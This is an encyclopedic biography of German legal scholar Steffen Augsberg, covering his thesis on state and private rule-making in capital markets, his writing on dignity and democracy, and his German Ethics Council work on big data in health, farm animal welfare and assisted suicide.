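# Steffen Augsberg: public law scholar at Giessen and former member of the German Ethics Council

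## Legal training, academic posts and scholarship

Steffen Augsberg, born in Giessen in 1976, is a German legal scholar. Since 2013 he has held a chair at Justus Liebig University Giessen in public law, which governs the state and its relations with citizens and consists chiefly of constitutional and administrative law. From 2016 to 2024 he sat on the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), an independent expert body that advises parliament and the government on ethical questions, especially in the life sciences. Outside public law, people know him mainly through the Council, where he led the working groups behind its reports on big data and health (2017) and on farm animals (2020). His earliest writing was on stock exchanges and accounting standards.

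The German Ethics Council Act (2007) provides for 26 members. The Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the federal government each propose half, and the President of the Bundestag appoints them for four-year terms, renewable once. Members of federal or state legislatures or governments may not serve. The Council chooses its own subjects or takes them on request from the Bundestag or the federal government, and it may set up working groups. An Opinion (Stellungnahme), the Council's term for its long reports, therefore belongs to the Council and not to the member who led the drafting, although the Act lets members record their dissent in the text.

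Augsberg served the two terms that the Act allows. His second ended in late April 2024, when the terms of 20 members expired (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024). In *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*, a leaflet in which the Council's 2016 members introduced themselves, he called lawyers "Demokratie-Konkretisierer", people who make democracy concrete, because somebody has to put the results of democratic procedure into legal form, check them against higher-ranking law and apply them. He added that public lawyers have important things to contribute on procedure and on proposals that fit the existing legal system. His statement was unchanged in the 2020 edition. It is a modest account of what a lawyer brings to an ethics council, since it covers how to decide and leaves open what the right decision would be.

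### Education and posts

In Germany, law students finish university with a first state examination. A clerkship of about two years in courts, public authorities and law firms leads to a second, which qualifies them to work as judges or practising lawyers. Future professors also write a doctoral thesis and then complete a habilitation, a further academic qualification that normally requires another large piece of research. This usually takes several years, during which they work as a professor's assistant.

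According to his biography on the German Ethics Council's website, Steffen Augsberg studied law in Trier and Munich from 1995 to 2000 and passed the first examination in 2000. He then worked as a research assistant at Heidelberg University's Institute for German and European Administrative Law and received his doctorate from the university in 2002. He completed his clerkship at the District Court of Lübeck and passed the second examination in 2004. From December 2004 to October 2011 he was an assistant at the Institute of Constitutional Law in Cologne, where he completed his habilitation in 2011. The biography gives neither a subject nor a title for the habilitation thesis, and his library catalogue record in RelBib, *Augsberg, Steffen 1976-*, does not mention the thesis.

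Augsberg held his first chair, in public law and particularly health care law, at Saarland University from October 2011 to March 2013. In April 2013 he took up a general public law chair at Giessen. He joined the scientific advisory board of the Federal Centre for Health Education in 2023. According to the RelBib record, Ino Augsberg, the legal theorist at Kiel, is his twin brother. The two have published in neighbouring fields and once in the same volume.

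### Who makes the rules: the 2003 book

Augsberg wrote his doctoral thesis under Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann, a leading figure in the reform of German administrative law scholarship. It was published in 2003 as *Rechtsetzung zwischen Staat und Gesellschaft* ("law-making between state and society"), with a subtitle about differentiated ways of steering the capital market. The thesis starts from the claim that statutes cannot handle some steering tasks. Augsberg quotes the constitutional lawyer Georg Jellinek, who had already complained that the machinery of legislation was far too cumbersome. The older remedy was to let the executive make rules by a simpler procedure. Augsberg examines another, in which the state shares rule-making with private bodies.

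He gives several reasons why the state might want to. Citizens expect more of it than it can pay for. It lacks information, and parts of society resist being steered. Businesses also follow international developments and need rules to change before a national parliament can react. All of these problems are acute in finance, because new instruments fall outside the old legal categories and capital can move to wherever the rules are lightest (regulatory arbitrage).

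Augsberg carefully defines private rules and considers whether the state has a monopoly on making law. On his account, a norm that comes exclusively from private parties is not a legal norm, though it can still bind people socially. Such norms may standardise a practice, fill gaps in a statute, test a rule before parliament adopts it or prevent a statute from being passed. Industries have often written their own codes with possible legislation in mind, which makes self-regulation harder to judge than its defenders sometimes suggest.

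Private rule-making raises a constitutional problem of legitimacy. Under Article 20 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, all state authority comes from the people, but nobody elected the accountants who draft an accounting standard that may determine how every large company reports its profits. Augsberg tests private rule-making against the principle of democracy, the rule of law (above all the separation of powers and the clarity and publication of norms) and fundamental rights. Those rights protect private parties from interference, may entitle them to take part, and oblige the state to protect third parties from what others agree among themselves.

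Augsberg's solution is to require that private rules be compatible with the common good, and to back this with safeguards that compensate for the missing parliamentary vote. The state can set the goals in advance, examine a private text before giving it any legal effect, and prescribe how the private body works, including who has a seat, whether the drafts are public and who may comment. Courts, parliament, the administration and the wider public then provide different kinds of control. Groups in society must also be able to organise and willing to cooperate, and Augsberg discusses both the interests that never manage to organise and the free riders who benefit from a rule without helping to make or keep it.

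The middle part of the book sorts the rules of the German capital market into four types, by how close the rule-maker is to the state. The closest type consists of private interests that the state has organized in public-law form. The chamber of auditors, for example, is a public corporation that passes bylaws for the profession. Its authority comes partly from the statute that created it and partly from its members, but the authority it draws from members weakens when a bylaw affects non-members.

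In the next type, the state makes the law but refers to a private text. A static reference adopts the text as it stood on a given date, so parliament knows what it is enacting. With a dynamic reference, the law follows whatever version is current, so the private author can change the content of the law without a further vote. Augsberg's most detailed case is section 342 of the Commercial Code, the legal basis for the German accounting standards body. Once the Federal Ministry of Justice has published that body's recommendations, the law presumes that a group of companies that follows them has kept proper group accounts. Augsberg considers whether this amounts to an independent power to make law, a delegation of public authority or a reference that fills in an open legal norm. He then examines the safeguards in turn, asking how the body chooses its members, whether outsiders get a hearing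 and who funds it. The book devotes separate sections to membership fees, donations and income from selling the standards, because a standard-setter that depends on money from the companies it sets standards for has an obvious problem with independence.

Associations and contracts are further from the state and make binding rules within a framework of private law. The most striking example is the rulebook of the Neuer Markt, the Frankfurt exchange's segment for young growth companies. Companies accepted the rulebook by contract, but Augsberg also had to address the right of the operator, Deutsche Börse AG, to change it unilaterally, which weakens consent as a justification for the rules. Deutsche Börse closed the segment in the year the book came out.

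At the far end are codes without legal force, and his examples include two from Germany. The country first tried to govern company takeovers through a voluntary code, but its lack of binding force caused problems, and a statute replaced it in 2002. The Corporate Governance Code, in which a commission sets out how boards should run listed companies, remained a code, but another 2002 statute required those companies to declare whether they followed it.

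Augsberg wants to derive a strategy from this variety. Private parties may write much of the text, but they do not decide how far their own power extends. The state still decides whether a matter needs rules and how intensively to regulate it, either by acting alone or by cooperating in whichever form suits the task. It also remains responsible for the safeguards, and must then monitor the arrangement and correct it when it fails.

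The argument rests on the premise that the state knows too little about the markets, yet it requires the same state to choose the right instrument and supervise the result. The emphasis on procedure partly resolves this tension, since a ministry can check who sits on a committee and who pays for it without being able to write an accounting standard itself. But the ministry can hardly judge from a committee's composition whether the standard is any good, so the scheme depends on courts, public criticism and later correction for that.

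Möslein (2019) cites the book in *Regelsetzung im Privatrecht*, a collection on rule-making in private law, both among works on "regulated self-regulation" and among calls by public lawyers for a general science of rule-making that spans public and private law. Augsberg wrote a chapter for the same collection, which grew out of a Munich workshop in October 2016. The chapter treats rule-making as an interaction between state and private actors. In its title, Augsberg asks whether a "Steuerungsdurcheinander" (a muddle of steering) can give way to a regulatory strategy, a move his thesis had set out as a programme sixteen years earlier. Judging by the volume's index, the chapter returns to the types of rule-making, the make-up of rule-making bodies, binding force and legitimacy.

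### Method, dignity and economic rights

A thesis like this already implies a view of what legal scholars should do. German jurists traditionally interpret the law in force. The reformers around Schmidt-Aßmann also wanted scholars to study how law steers behaviour and to help legislators design it, drawing on economics and the social sciences. Critics feared that lawyers would borrow theories they had not mastered and neglect the craft that courts rely on. Augsberg addressed this debate in a long 2009 essay, *Die aktuelle Methodendiskussion*, whose subtitle asks whether the debate amounts to a renaissance of the philosophy of science. This framing puts more weight on what makes legal scholarship a science than on which tools lawyers should use. Private lawyers have since had a similar debate. Möslein reports a growing view among them that scholars should help rule-makers choose their instruments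 as well as work on existing law.

Augsberg's work on human dignity was closer to the Council's later business. His 2010 essay *Würde des Menschen als Gattungswesen* concerns the dignity of the human being as a member of the species, and in its subtitle he describes the problem as the "Verrechtlichung" (turning into law) of the species argument. According to this argument in bioethics, certain acts, such as reproductive cloning, are wrong even if they injure no identifiable person, because they damage something that belongs to humanity as such. The Federal Constitutional Court had used the phrase in Augsberg's title in a 1992 decision about a horror film, where it held that dignity means the dignity of the human being as a species-being as well as that of the individual.

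Whether lawyers accept the step matters a great deal, because the Basic Law declares dignity inviolable, and on the prevailing view no competing interest can outweigh it. An ethical argument that the law accepts as a matter of dignity therefore becomes almost impossible to answer. The step offers protection where no individual victim exists yet, but the state could also use dignity against the people who hold it, by forbidding them choices in the name of humankind. An appeal to the species also raises the question of why the species boundary should matter so much. The German Ethics Council's biography of Augsberg lists "ethical problems of anthropocentrism" among his main interests, and he later pursued them in his work on animals.

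*Das kollektive Moment der Wirtschaftsgrundrechte* (2014) addresses a similar question about individuals and groups. It concerns the collective element in economic fundamental rights, such as the freedom to choose an occupation and the protection of property, which textbooks usually present as one person's defence against the state. The essay appeared in a volume, co-edited by Ino Augsberg, that aimed to recover the social dimension of fundamental rights. Economic rights are a good test of this idea. A share in a company is property, but it is worth little without company law, an exchange and other people willing to trade. If a right depends on such institutions, a court that looks only at the owner may miss what needs protecting. The opposing worry is that once a right serves a collective order, somebody can invoke that order to limit the individual.

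### What democracy can manage

Augsberg's 2003 book dealt with the overburdened statute, while *Gesellschaftlicher Wandel und Demokratie* (2013) deals with the overburdened parliament and the capacity of parliamentary democracy in complex societies. It appeared in a collection whose title combines three diagnoses of the time: postnational democracy, in which decisions move above the nation state; "post-democracy", in which elections continue while power drifts to elites; and a new statism. Complexity can weaken the case for parliaments, because the problems outgrow what generalist politicians understand, but it can also strengthen it, because a society with many conflicting interests needs a place to fight things out in public.

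Political parties belong to the same subject, and the German Ethics Council's biography of Augsberg lists a forthcoming work, *Parteien-Konstitution*. Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, parties take part in forming the political will of the people. Citizens may found them freely, but their internal order must be democratic. A party is thus a private association with a constitutional task, and it stands between state and society like the exchanges and standard-setters in the thesis. Strict rules on parties' internal affairs would let the state shape the competition that is supposed to control it, while very loose rules could let a small, closed group choose the candidates.

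From April to September 2019, Augsberg was a fellow at the Alfried Krupp Wissenschaftskolleg in Greifswald, an institute for advanced study. Wiko Greifswald's *Professor Dr. Steffen Augsberg* describes his project there, "Design limits of democracy", in which he examines why so many observers feel that democratic institutions cannot cope with present regulatory problems. He proposes two causes. The first is that people increasingly treat governments' emergency mechanisms for reacting to crises as the normal case. The second is that people do not see conflict as productive or as necessary for democracy to function, and instead look to politics for "correct" solutions, an idealised unity and a common good whose content is fixed in advance.

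He suspects that such expectations rest on leftovers of natural law, the idea that right answers exist independently of any vote, and on a belief in science, especially natural science. He voiced this suspicion while sitting on a council of experts himself. On this view, an expert body can usefully inform a political dispute but is wrong to claim that it has settled it.

The project challenges the legal model that Wiko Greifswald's summary calls the "classical linear concept of legitimation". German constitutional lawyers commonly picture democratic authority as a chain: the people elect the parliament, the parliament elects the chancellor, ministers direct their officials, and each official act traces back to the voters. Augsberg wanted to set this model against "post-identitarian" alternatives, which start from difference and so do not presuppose a single people with a single will. He thinks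 the Basic Law leaves room for such alternatives because it defines democracy only in rough outline.

The chain's great advantage is that anyone can check it. If a link is missing, the act lacks authority. A theory built on difference needs another test of when a decision is legitimate enough. Without one, it might excuse the informal power that the 2003 book tried to constrain. Augsberg might look for such a test in that book. It made the common good a condition of private rule-making, which fits poorly with his later distrust of the term, but it relied heavily on procedure to secure it: mixed membership, open drafts, review and the chance to correct mistakes.

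## The Council's opinion on big data and health, 2016 to 2017

Augsberg took his seat on 28 April 2016, when a partly new German Ethics Council held its first meeting under the theologian Peter Dabrock. He credited public lawyers with special knowledge of the constitutional framework, in addition to the skill in procedure he claimed for them in the Deutscher Ethikrat leaflet. He needed both for his first large assignment, as head of the working group on big data and health, because the group inherited an unfinished text and its subject was governed by a constitutional right.

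### Restarting the project

The Council had opened the project in May 2015 with a public conference of more than 500 people. Its first working group met 13 times but did not finish before its members' terms ended, because other Opinions had priority. A new group met 27 times in 16 months and kept only a few of its predecessor's passages, according to Dabrock (2017), in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Big Data und Gesundheit“*.

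It also broadened the topic. The old group had focused on health apps and wearables such as smart watches. Augsberg thought this a little too narrow, since big data does not depend on particular hardware. A hospital's laboratory values or a search engine's logs raise the same questions as data from a fitness tracker.

In *Big Data und Gesundheit*, his slides for a meeting with the Austrian and Swiss ethics commissions, Augsberg (2017) put the whole process at two and a half years. Besides the 14 conference speakers, the Council heard eight outside experts, among them the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Two of the eight joined the working group, the writer Sascha Lobo in 2015 and the machine-learning researcher Thomas Hofmann from 2016. A public survey in February and March 2017 brought 42 replies, 11 of them from private individuals. Augsberg did not present this small number of replies as a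 measure of public opinion. He said the group had used them mainly to confirm that it had overlooked nothing important and to hear what interested parties cared about.

### Patterns and causes

The Council published the Opinion on 30 November 2017. Augsberg (2017), in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Big Data und Gesundheit“*, told journalists that the group had looked for a middle way between glorifying big data and demonising it. He presented a working definition that he admitted might sound unwieldy. It describes big data as handling large data sets to find patterns and gain new insights, using information technology that has to keep developing because the data are so plentiful, varied and fast.

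The definition includes the "three Vs" of the international debate: volume, variety and velocity. Augsberg put less weight on the volume of data than on the purpose of the analysis and its largely automatic operation. Variety means that analysts take seemingly unrelated data out of their original contexts and relate them to one another in new ones. Velocity means that data are processed far faster than humans could process them.

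Many writers add a fourth V, veracity, for the quality of the data. The group left it out of the definition and treated it as a matter for regulation. Augsberg later remarked that larger data sets make individual falsifications matter less. That is true of scattered errors, but not of a bias that runs through the whole collection. For example, if a shopping database leaves out people who pay cash, adding more card payments will not correct the omission.

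Big data methods mostly yield correlations, which show that two things occur together but not that one causes the other. Augsberg accepted that, with enough good data, correlational statements could become as precise as causal ones. But he did not expect them to replace causal models for the time being, and he wanted evidence-based medicine to supplement and check them.

The full German text, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Big Data und Gesundheit* (2017), gives the example of an automated blood analysis that diagnoses anaemia. Most people with this diagnosis benefit from iron supplements, or at least are not harmed by them. But about one European in 300 has hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron, and the same treatment would make the illness far worse. A rule based on the average patient fails these people unless someone who understands the disease adds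 an exception.

Augsberg had to defend this position two weeks later. In the transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Treffen der Ethikräte Deutschlands, Österreichs und der Schweiz* (2017), the Austrian physician and theologian Matthias Beck asks whether the scientific paradigm is beginning to tip. Augsberg thought that went too far. He rejected the claim, associated with the American journalist Chris Anderson, that numbers speak for themselves and theory has come to an end. He said causal knowledge would remain a kind of "Urmeter", the standard metre against which people check other measures. He had already played on Anderson's phrase in the title of a 2016 article on big data in transplant law, so he brought this view to the Council's work. The Opinion applies it by demanding that medical applications of big data pass the established clinical tests for safety and efficacy.

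### Why the existing rules fit badly

The group argued for some time about whether law or ethics should come first in the text. It chose law so that readers would see where the rules fail before asking which values any new rules must protect.

The constitutional starting point is informational self-determination, the right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's own personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised it as part of the general right of personality in a 1983 case about the census. Data protection law, which puts the right into practice, was changing quickly in 2017 because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation would apply from May 2018. The Council welcomed the reform but thought it left the main difficulty unresolved, since most of the rules assume that somebody collects known data for a known purpose.

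*Big Data and Health* (2017), the official English summary of the German Ethics Council's opinion, describes how big data conflicts with data protection principles. Purpose limitation allows the use of personal data only for the purposes for which they were collected. But researchers may want to compare laboratory values that a hospital recorded years earlier to treat a patient with whole genomes, a use that nobody could have named at the start. Data minimisation requires collecting as little data as possible, whereas big data methods become more powerful with more data. The Council held that the danger to self-determination grows with the amount stored, and that people therefore need better protection than data minimisation, which would largely rule out big data if fully applied.

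Consent has a similar weakness, because patients can only agree meaningfully to what somebody can explain to them, and later uses of their data are often unknown. The Council doubted that people understand what they are agreeing to even when big data is not involved. Once they have agreed, they can no longer follow where their data go, and every further use formally requires new consent.

Anonymised data need less protection only as long as they cannot be linked to a person, and combining data can restore that link. The full text cites research showing that four rough points in space and time are enough to identify an individual with 95 percent probability. Many people are in a given district at eight in the morning, but far fewer are also at a particular clinic at noon. Each further point excludes most of those who remain, so removing names gives little protection. Rights to information,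 correction and deletion help only people who know which companies hold their data, which few people can find out.

The Council therefore concluded that anyone who wants neither to prohibit big data nor to accept large gaps in protection must supplement the old instruments and perhaps replace some of them. Augsberg acknowledged that legislators had just finished a difficult reform and would hardly want to begin a more fundamental one.

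### When a shopping receipt becomes health data

Data protection law also gives special protection to certain classes of data, including health data. In his slides, Augsberg pointed out that lawyers continued to grade data by sensitivity even though the 1983 judgment had already held that automated processing leaves no datum "trivial".

The full text gives an example of how ordinary records can suggest a health risk when combined. A customer regularly buys wine at a supermarket using a loyalty card and does not take part in their health insurer's bonus programme. Neither record is remarkable on its own, but somebody who combines them may place the customer in a high-risk group. The inference might be quite wrong if the customer exercises without a fitness tracker and buys healthy food at a weekly market where nobody scans a card. In other cases it may be correct. The Council also mentions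 research that predicted depression from the visual features and metadata of Instagram pictures.

The receipt and the holiday photograph became health data only through what somebody later did with them. A law that fixes which data get strict protection when they are collected will therefore miss both. Augsberg concluded that data protection must abandon the outdated idea that data have a fixed sensitivity, and adapt to their constant recombination.

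The Council still describes health data that can be attributed to a person as particularly sensitive, which sounds like the category it wants to leave behind. The two positions are compatible if that category remains as a minimum and the context of use decides everything else. The Council also rather undervalues a practical merit of fixed classes, which is that an inspector can apply them on the first day, whereas a test that depends on later use works only if somebody can observe that use.

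### Data sovereignty

The Council proposed "data sovereignty", which it defined as responsibly shaping informational freedom in a way that suits the opportunities and risks of big data. The term was already in use, and Augsberg complained that people used it in opposite senses, neither of which the Council intended. Some meant traditional data protection under a new name, while others wanted a fresh start, which in practice often meant weaker protection.

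Sovereignty also did not mean ownership, which gives someone a permanent relationship to a thing and the right to exclude everyone else from it. Augsberg considered such a right over data largely illusory, and the Council thought it a poor means of securing sovereignty. People should instead have the power to decide what content they use in relating to the world around them, and to intervene effectively in the flow of data that concerns them. A patient might let a clinic use her scans for cancer research, refuse to pass them to an insurer and later change her mind about the research. To do this, she needs control over how the scans are used, which owning them would not by itself give her. Ownership is even more awkward for genetic data, which also reveal something about relatives.

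The word "responsible" means that self-determination has to take account of solidarity with other people and of justice. For example, if health insurers reward customers who share fitness data, those who decline will pay more, however healthily they live. The Council saw this as a penalty for exercising informational self-determination. Premiums based on behaviour would also undermine statutory insurance, whose members support one another largely without regard to risks from individual behaviour.

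The definition's weak point is the phrase about what "suits" the chances and risks. People who disagree about how to weigh medical progress against privacy will also disagree about what suits those chances and risks, and the definition gives them no way to settle the matter. Augsberg was fairly open about this, calling the term a "Chiffre" (a cipher) for a complex set of aims. The term names a goal clearly enough, but a court could not use it to decide a case, so its practical effect depends on the instruments used to pursue that goal.

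### The proposed tools

The Council's most controversial proposal is "data donation", which would allow individuals to give comprehensive consent for clinical and medical research to use their data without a narrow purpose. The Council requires that donors first learn about the possible consequences, including those for family members, and that there be a suitable infrastructure for storing and passing on the data.

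Other consent models require more of the people who want the data. Under "cascading" consent, already familiar from biobanks, participants can choose to decide once for everything, at regular intervals, or separately for each use, or they can delegate the decision to an independent trustee. The Council recommended these models as an additional safeguard even where the law allows research without consent.

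Few people want to answer a request every time a company processes something about them. The Council therefore proposed "data agents", software that manages the flow of data according to preferences its user has set. An agent could pass heart-rate readings to a university study, block the same readings for advertisers and refer unusual requests to the user. The agents would need standard interfaces, and auditors or certifiers would have to check that the agents follow their users' preferences. Systems that take in personal data should normally also be able to delete them.

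Traceability supports all of this, because people can withdraw their data only if they can find it. In his slides, Augsberg mentioned digital "watermarks" that would make it possible to follow data and intervene afterwards. He also wanted developers to build in privacy from the start and collect data less indiscriminately, favouring "smart data" over big data.

Much of the detail would come from outside parliament. Augsberg gave a European code of conduct for mobile health apps as an example of co-regulation, in which private bodies write rules within a framework the state supports or supervises. The Council also recommended quality seals and independent data auditors, possibly modelled on financial auditing and company accounting. That comparison is close to the subject of Augsberg's doctoral thesis, but nothing in the recommendation identifies who suggested it.

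Augsberg insisted that statute remains the central instrument, citing the constitutional doctrine that parliament must decide essential matters itself. The Council's wording leans somewhat the other way, giving voluntary commitments and certification priority over detailed legal rules as long as the voluntary measures work. The two positions are compatible if parliament sets the framework and industry fills in the details. Someone must still judge when a voluntary scheme has stopped working, which is hard if the companies that run it also hold the information. The Council also wanted the state to step in where organisations cannot or will not give people control, and it proposed considering strict liability, under which companies would pay for damage without proof of fault.

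At the December meeting Ina Wagner, a member of the Austrian commission who works on technology design, raised a more basic objection. She said the Council seemed to accept big data as unstoppable and then add protection, when it could have asked what society wants from the technology. Augsberg conceded that this partly reflected the habits of lawyers and theologians, but he also defended it on principle. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he described innovation as a discovery procedure whose results nobody can prescribe in advance. He said an ethics council should therefore name limits and leave the rest to markets and technical development.

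This was his own liberal reading, and the Opinion does not fully support it. It calls on public authorities to ensure that data infrastructure for medicine is built under public oversight, so that hospitals and researchers do not depend on commercial providers.

### Praise, criticism and a dissenting vote

Bitkom (2017), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the Opinion on the day it appeared. Its president, Achim Berg, was pleased that the Council had recognised the potential of big data, which he called the key to more successful and gentler treatment. He described the protection of health data as central but did not mention strict liability. Bitkom added that 75 percent of Germans would share their health data for research.

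The same recommendations alarmed critics. Görlitzer (2017) wrote in *Im Interesse der Forschung*, published in *BIOSKOP*, a magazine critical of biotechnology, that the proposals tended to change data protection in the interest of medical research. His main example was purpose limitation. He compared data donation to the "blank cheque" that participants already sign for biobanks and for the National Cohort, a large German health study, when they agree to research whose content they cannot know. He quoted Ursula Klingmüller, a systems biologist in the working group, who had called the existing rules very rigid and focused on data minimisation. BIOSKOP (2019) repeated the charge of a blank cheque. *Deutscher Ethikrat contra NAKO-Gesundheitsstudie?*, on the website of the Grundrechtekomitee, a civil rights committee, adds that the Council does not question this type of research at all, although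 others do.

Augsberg did not answer *BIOSKOP* directly, but at the December meeting he addressed the general suspicion that data sovereignty was a slogan for "overcoming" data protection. He said the group had no intention of replacing data protection and wanted to revive its basic principles, by which he mainly meant correcting the unequal power between individuals and those who process their data.

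Görlitzer is right that the Council's proposal loosens purpose limitation, since it explicitly asks for consent without strict earmarking. Augsberg's reply concerns the rule's aim, which can still be achieved by other means when the rule itself is weakened. Whether that happens here depends on trustees, agents and traceable data, most of which did not yet exist in ordinary medical practice. The critics would have been proved right if a legislator had adopted data donation first and left the rest for later.

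One Council member, the physician Christiane Fischer, added a dissenting vote of about six pages to the published opinion. She also ran MEZIS, an initiative of doctors who seek independence from the pharmaceutical industry. Fischer acknowledged that big data could reveal how social conditions affect health. But she measured progress by the individual's inalienable rights, and she denied that these rights conflict with the common good, because protecting them is part of what a free constitutional state is.

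She therefore wanted to keep and extend purpose limitation and data minimisation. She wanted individuals to own their data and be able to exclude everyone else from it. Patient records, in her view, should stay on decentralised storage held by the patients, with encrypted copies at the family doctor's if necessary. She rejected cascading consent because it would allow broad permissions, and she accepted data donation only for a specific purpose.

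Fischer called it naive to rely on the industry's internal controls. In 2015 hackers took 80 million people's records from the health insurer Anthem, and in 2017 the American credit agency Equifax lost control of data on 143 million customers. These cases show how badly large companies can guard what they hold. They are weaker evidence that statutes would protect data better than codes, particularly since Fischer thought Germany's problem was less a lack of rules than a massive failure to enforce them.

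She concluded that society must do without big data, in research as elsewhere, if comprehensive data protection, effective anonymisation and a right to be forgotten are unattainable. She demanded anonymisation that makes re-identification impossible. Hardly any detailed data set could meet that standard, given what the Council had reported about identifying people from four points in space and time, so her condition comes close to a ban.

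Dabrock had argued at the press conference that giving up these chances for the sake of the old principles would be irresponsible towards the many people who could expect better health. But it was uncertain how much patients would lose without them. At the December meeting Markus Zimmermann, vice-president of the Swiss commission, distinguished the matching of cancer drugs to tumour profiles, which was already happening, from prevention based on enormous databases, which he called "Zukunftsmusik" (a thing of the future).

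## Farm animals, assisted suicide and the pandemic, 2018 to 2022

After the Council's work on big data, Augsberg led its working group on farm animals. The group finished its text near the end of the 2016–2020 term and was due to present it on 7 April 2020, but the Council used that press conference to explain its advice on the coronavirus crisis. By the time the Opinion came out on 16 June, Augsberg had begun his second term and the Council had a new chair, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx. Buyx (2020) introduced him to journalists as the group's speaker and thanked the former members who had worked on the text.

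### Animals in law and in the barn

The Deutscher Ethikrat's Opinion *Tierwohlachtung* (2020) ("respecting animal welfare") deals only with animals that farmers keep to produce food. It does not cover animal experiments, hunting, pets or ritual slaughter. It also leaves out the benefits of eating less meat for the climate or human health, so its case has to rest on the animals themselves.

In 1986 the German parliament added the term "fellow creature" to the Animal Welfare Act to describe animals. Since 1990 the Civil Code has distinguished animals from things, although many of the rules on things still apply to them. Since 2002 the Basic Law has required the state to protect animals. The Animal Welfare Act forbids causing an animal pain, suffering or harm without a "reasonable ground".

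Parliament did not define that phrase. Its meaning comes from ministries, expert reports and the authorities that apply the law, and the Council found a wide gap between the wording of the Act and what happens on farms. For example, a regulation requires that a breeding sow in a crate be able to lie on her side and stretch out her legs. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed this in 2016, but many crates remained too small, and a draft regulation of 2019 would have deleted the requirement. In return, sows would have spent much less time in crates, but farms would have had up to 17 years to adapt.

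In 2010 the Constitutional Court rejected cages that gave each laying hen 800 square centimetres, but farmers could keep using them until the end of 2025, or 2028 in cases of hardship. Hatcheries also killed the male chicks of laying breeds, which don't lay eggs and are unprofitable to raise for meat. The Federal Administrative Court held in 2019 that economic reasons alone do not justify this, but allowed it to continue for a transitional period.

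At the press conference, Augsberg (2020) said more bluntly that animal protection law uses lofty terms, while people accept, knowingly or not, that its rules are often watered down or turned into their opposite in practice. He reported that serious criminal lawyers speak of "institutionalised agricultural crime". In his view, everyone basically knows that this treatment of animals is wrong, so the question is why that knowledge has so little effect. He admitted that his call for more respect for animal welfare was not particularly original.

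### A value of their own

The Opinion's central ethical claim is that at least more highly developed animals have an "intrinsic value" (Eigenwert), so their needs count for their own sake. The Council bases this on their capacity for experience. If an animal can feel how people treat it, that treatment can be good or bad for the animal itself. Anyone who causes suffering must justify it, so people cannot use such animals however they like.

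The strength of an animal's claims depends on what it can experience. The Council ranks the ability to feel pain as the first morally relevant level. The next levels are suffering beyond pain, such as when an animal cannot live out its social behaviour, and then positive well-being. A chimpanzee's claims are therefore much closer to a human's than a snail's are. Researchers cannot measure these states directly, but they can test what animals choose and what obstacles they will overcome to get it. Hens prefer to lay in a nest. Hens given more natural surroundings also went back to scratching for food and bathing in sand, which is evidence against the old assumption that breeding had removed such needs.

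According to the Council, a farmer's wish to save money is rational in itself, but it is a "reasonable ground" in the legal sense only if it outweighs the general prohibition on killing animals or making them suffer. The Council denies that anyone can directly compare a pig's interest in avoiding pain with a shopper's interest in cheap meat. It wants people to weigh the moral principles that protect each interest, according to their importance in the particular case. This may only postpone the difficulty, because it is hard to say how much a principle weighs in a particular case without asking how badly the pig suffers and how much the shopper saves.

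The members did not agree on killing animals, and the Opinion gives no final answer. They agreed that people may kill animals to save human life and that nutrition does not require anyone to eat meat in present quantities. They left open whether the pleasure and culture of eating could justify slaughter. But on the Council's reasoning, anyone who thinks so must first allow the animal a significant span of life free of torment. Broilers hardly get that, because farmers may keep up to 26 of them on a square metre and usually send them to slaughter within weeks.

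In his own statement, Augsberg argued that some anthropocentrism is unavoidable in matters of knowledge, but that it does not require "moral isolationism" on behalf of the human species. The Opinion makes the same distinction between "structural" anthropocentrism, which means that humans inevitably do the judging, and "moral" anthropocentrism, which gives humans special moral worth.

Augsberg then argued that humans have a duty to other species because, as far as anyone knows, only humans develop systems of morality, an ability often cited as evidence of human superiority. He did not want to treat animals as the equals of humans, and he said it made little sense to ignore the differences. His argument answers an objection to caring about animals but does little to establish how much they count, so the Council also needed its account of what animals can feel.

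### Regulation before shopping

In a survey the Council cites, 94 percent of respondents agreed that people who use animals should give them a good life. Most people had not changed their shopping to match, which the Council suspected was due to ignorance, repression or indifference. It also noted that buyers of ready meals and guests in canteens often have no choice. The German Ethics Council (2020) therefore stated in its English press release that responsible treatment of farm animals is primarily a matter of regulation, and that appeals to consumers alone are not enough.

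The Council set out seven principles. It said that economic considerations alone cannot make suffering "unavoidable". Legislators should consider reversing the burden of justification, so that whoever restricts an animal must justify it. They should also rely more on indicators taken from the animals themselves, so that inspectors look at injuries and disturbed behaviour as well as measuring the pen. The bodies that turn the Act into detailed rules should work openly, represent animals' needs adequately and avoid conflicts of interest. The Council also wanted the costs of change to be shared fairly.

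The proposal about rule-making bodies is perhaps the most useful, because the Council had traced much of the failure to the rule-making stage. It is also the least certain to work, because animals cannot choose their representatives and a ministry that wants cheap meat can still appoint people who will go along with it.

Augsberg said the Council was not demanding that everyone become vegetarian. Buyx said it did not want to demonise the schnitzel, but added that a daily T-bone steak is not a human right. The Council welcomed the growing demand for plant-based substitutes.

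### Assisted suicide: from draft bill to court

Augsberg began working on assisted suicide before he joined the Council. In 2014 he co-wrote a draft bill with the Deutsche Stiftung Patientenschutz, a patients' protection foundation, to make "geschäftsmäßig" (businesslike) assistance with suicide a crime. In German law the term covers help that someone intends to give repeatedly, whether or not for money. The Bundestag passed such a ban in 2015 as section 217 of the Criminal Code. Augsberg later represented the Bundestag in the constitutional challenge to it, according to the author's note in the Humanistische Union's *Heteronome Fremdbestimmung* (2020).

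That article appeared in *vorgänge*, the journal of a civil rights association that had campaigned against the ban. In May 2019, about three weeks after the court hearing, the association had invited him to debate with Friedhelm Hufen, a constitutional lawyer with liberal views on the subject. According to the Humanistische Union's *Editorial* (2020), Hufen wanted to leave self-determination at the end of life largely unrestricted because it matters so much to the individual. Augsberg gave more weight to protecting life and to protecting people from decisions that others have really made for them. An example would be an elderly patient who asks to die because she feels she is a burden to her children.

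The Constitutional Court struck down section 217 on 26 February 2020. It held that the right to a self-determined death includes the freedom to take one's own life, to seek help from others and to accept it if offered. The state may not make this freedom depend on a serious illness or on motives it approves of, but nobody has a duty to assist.

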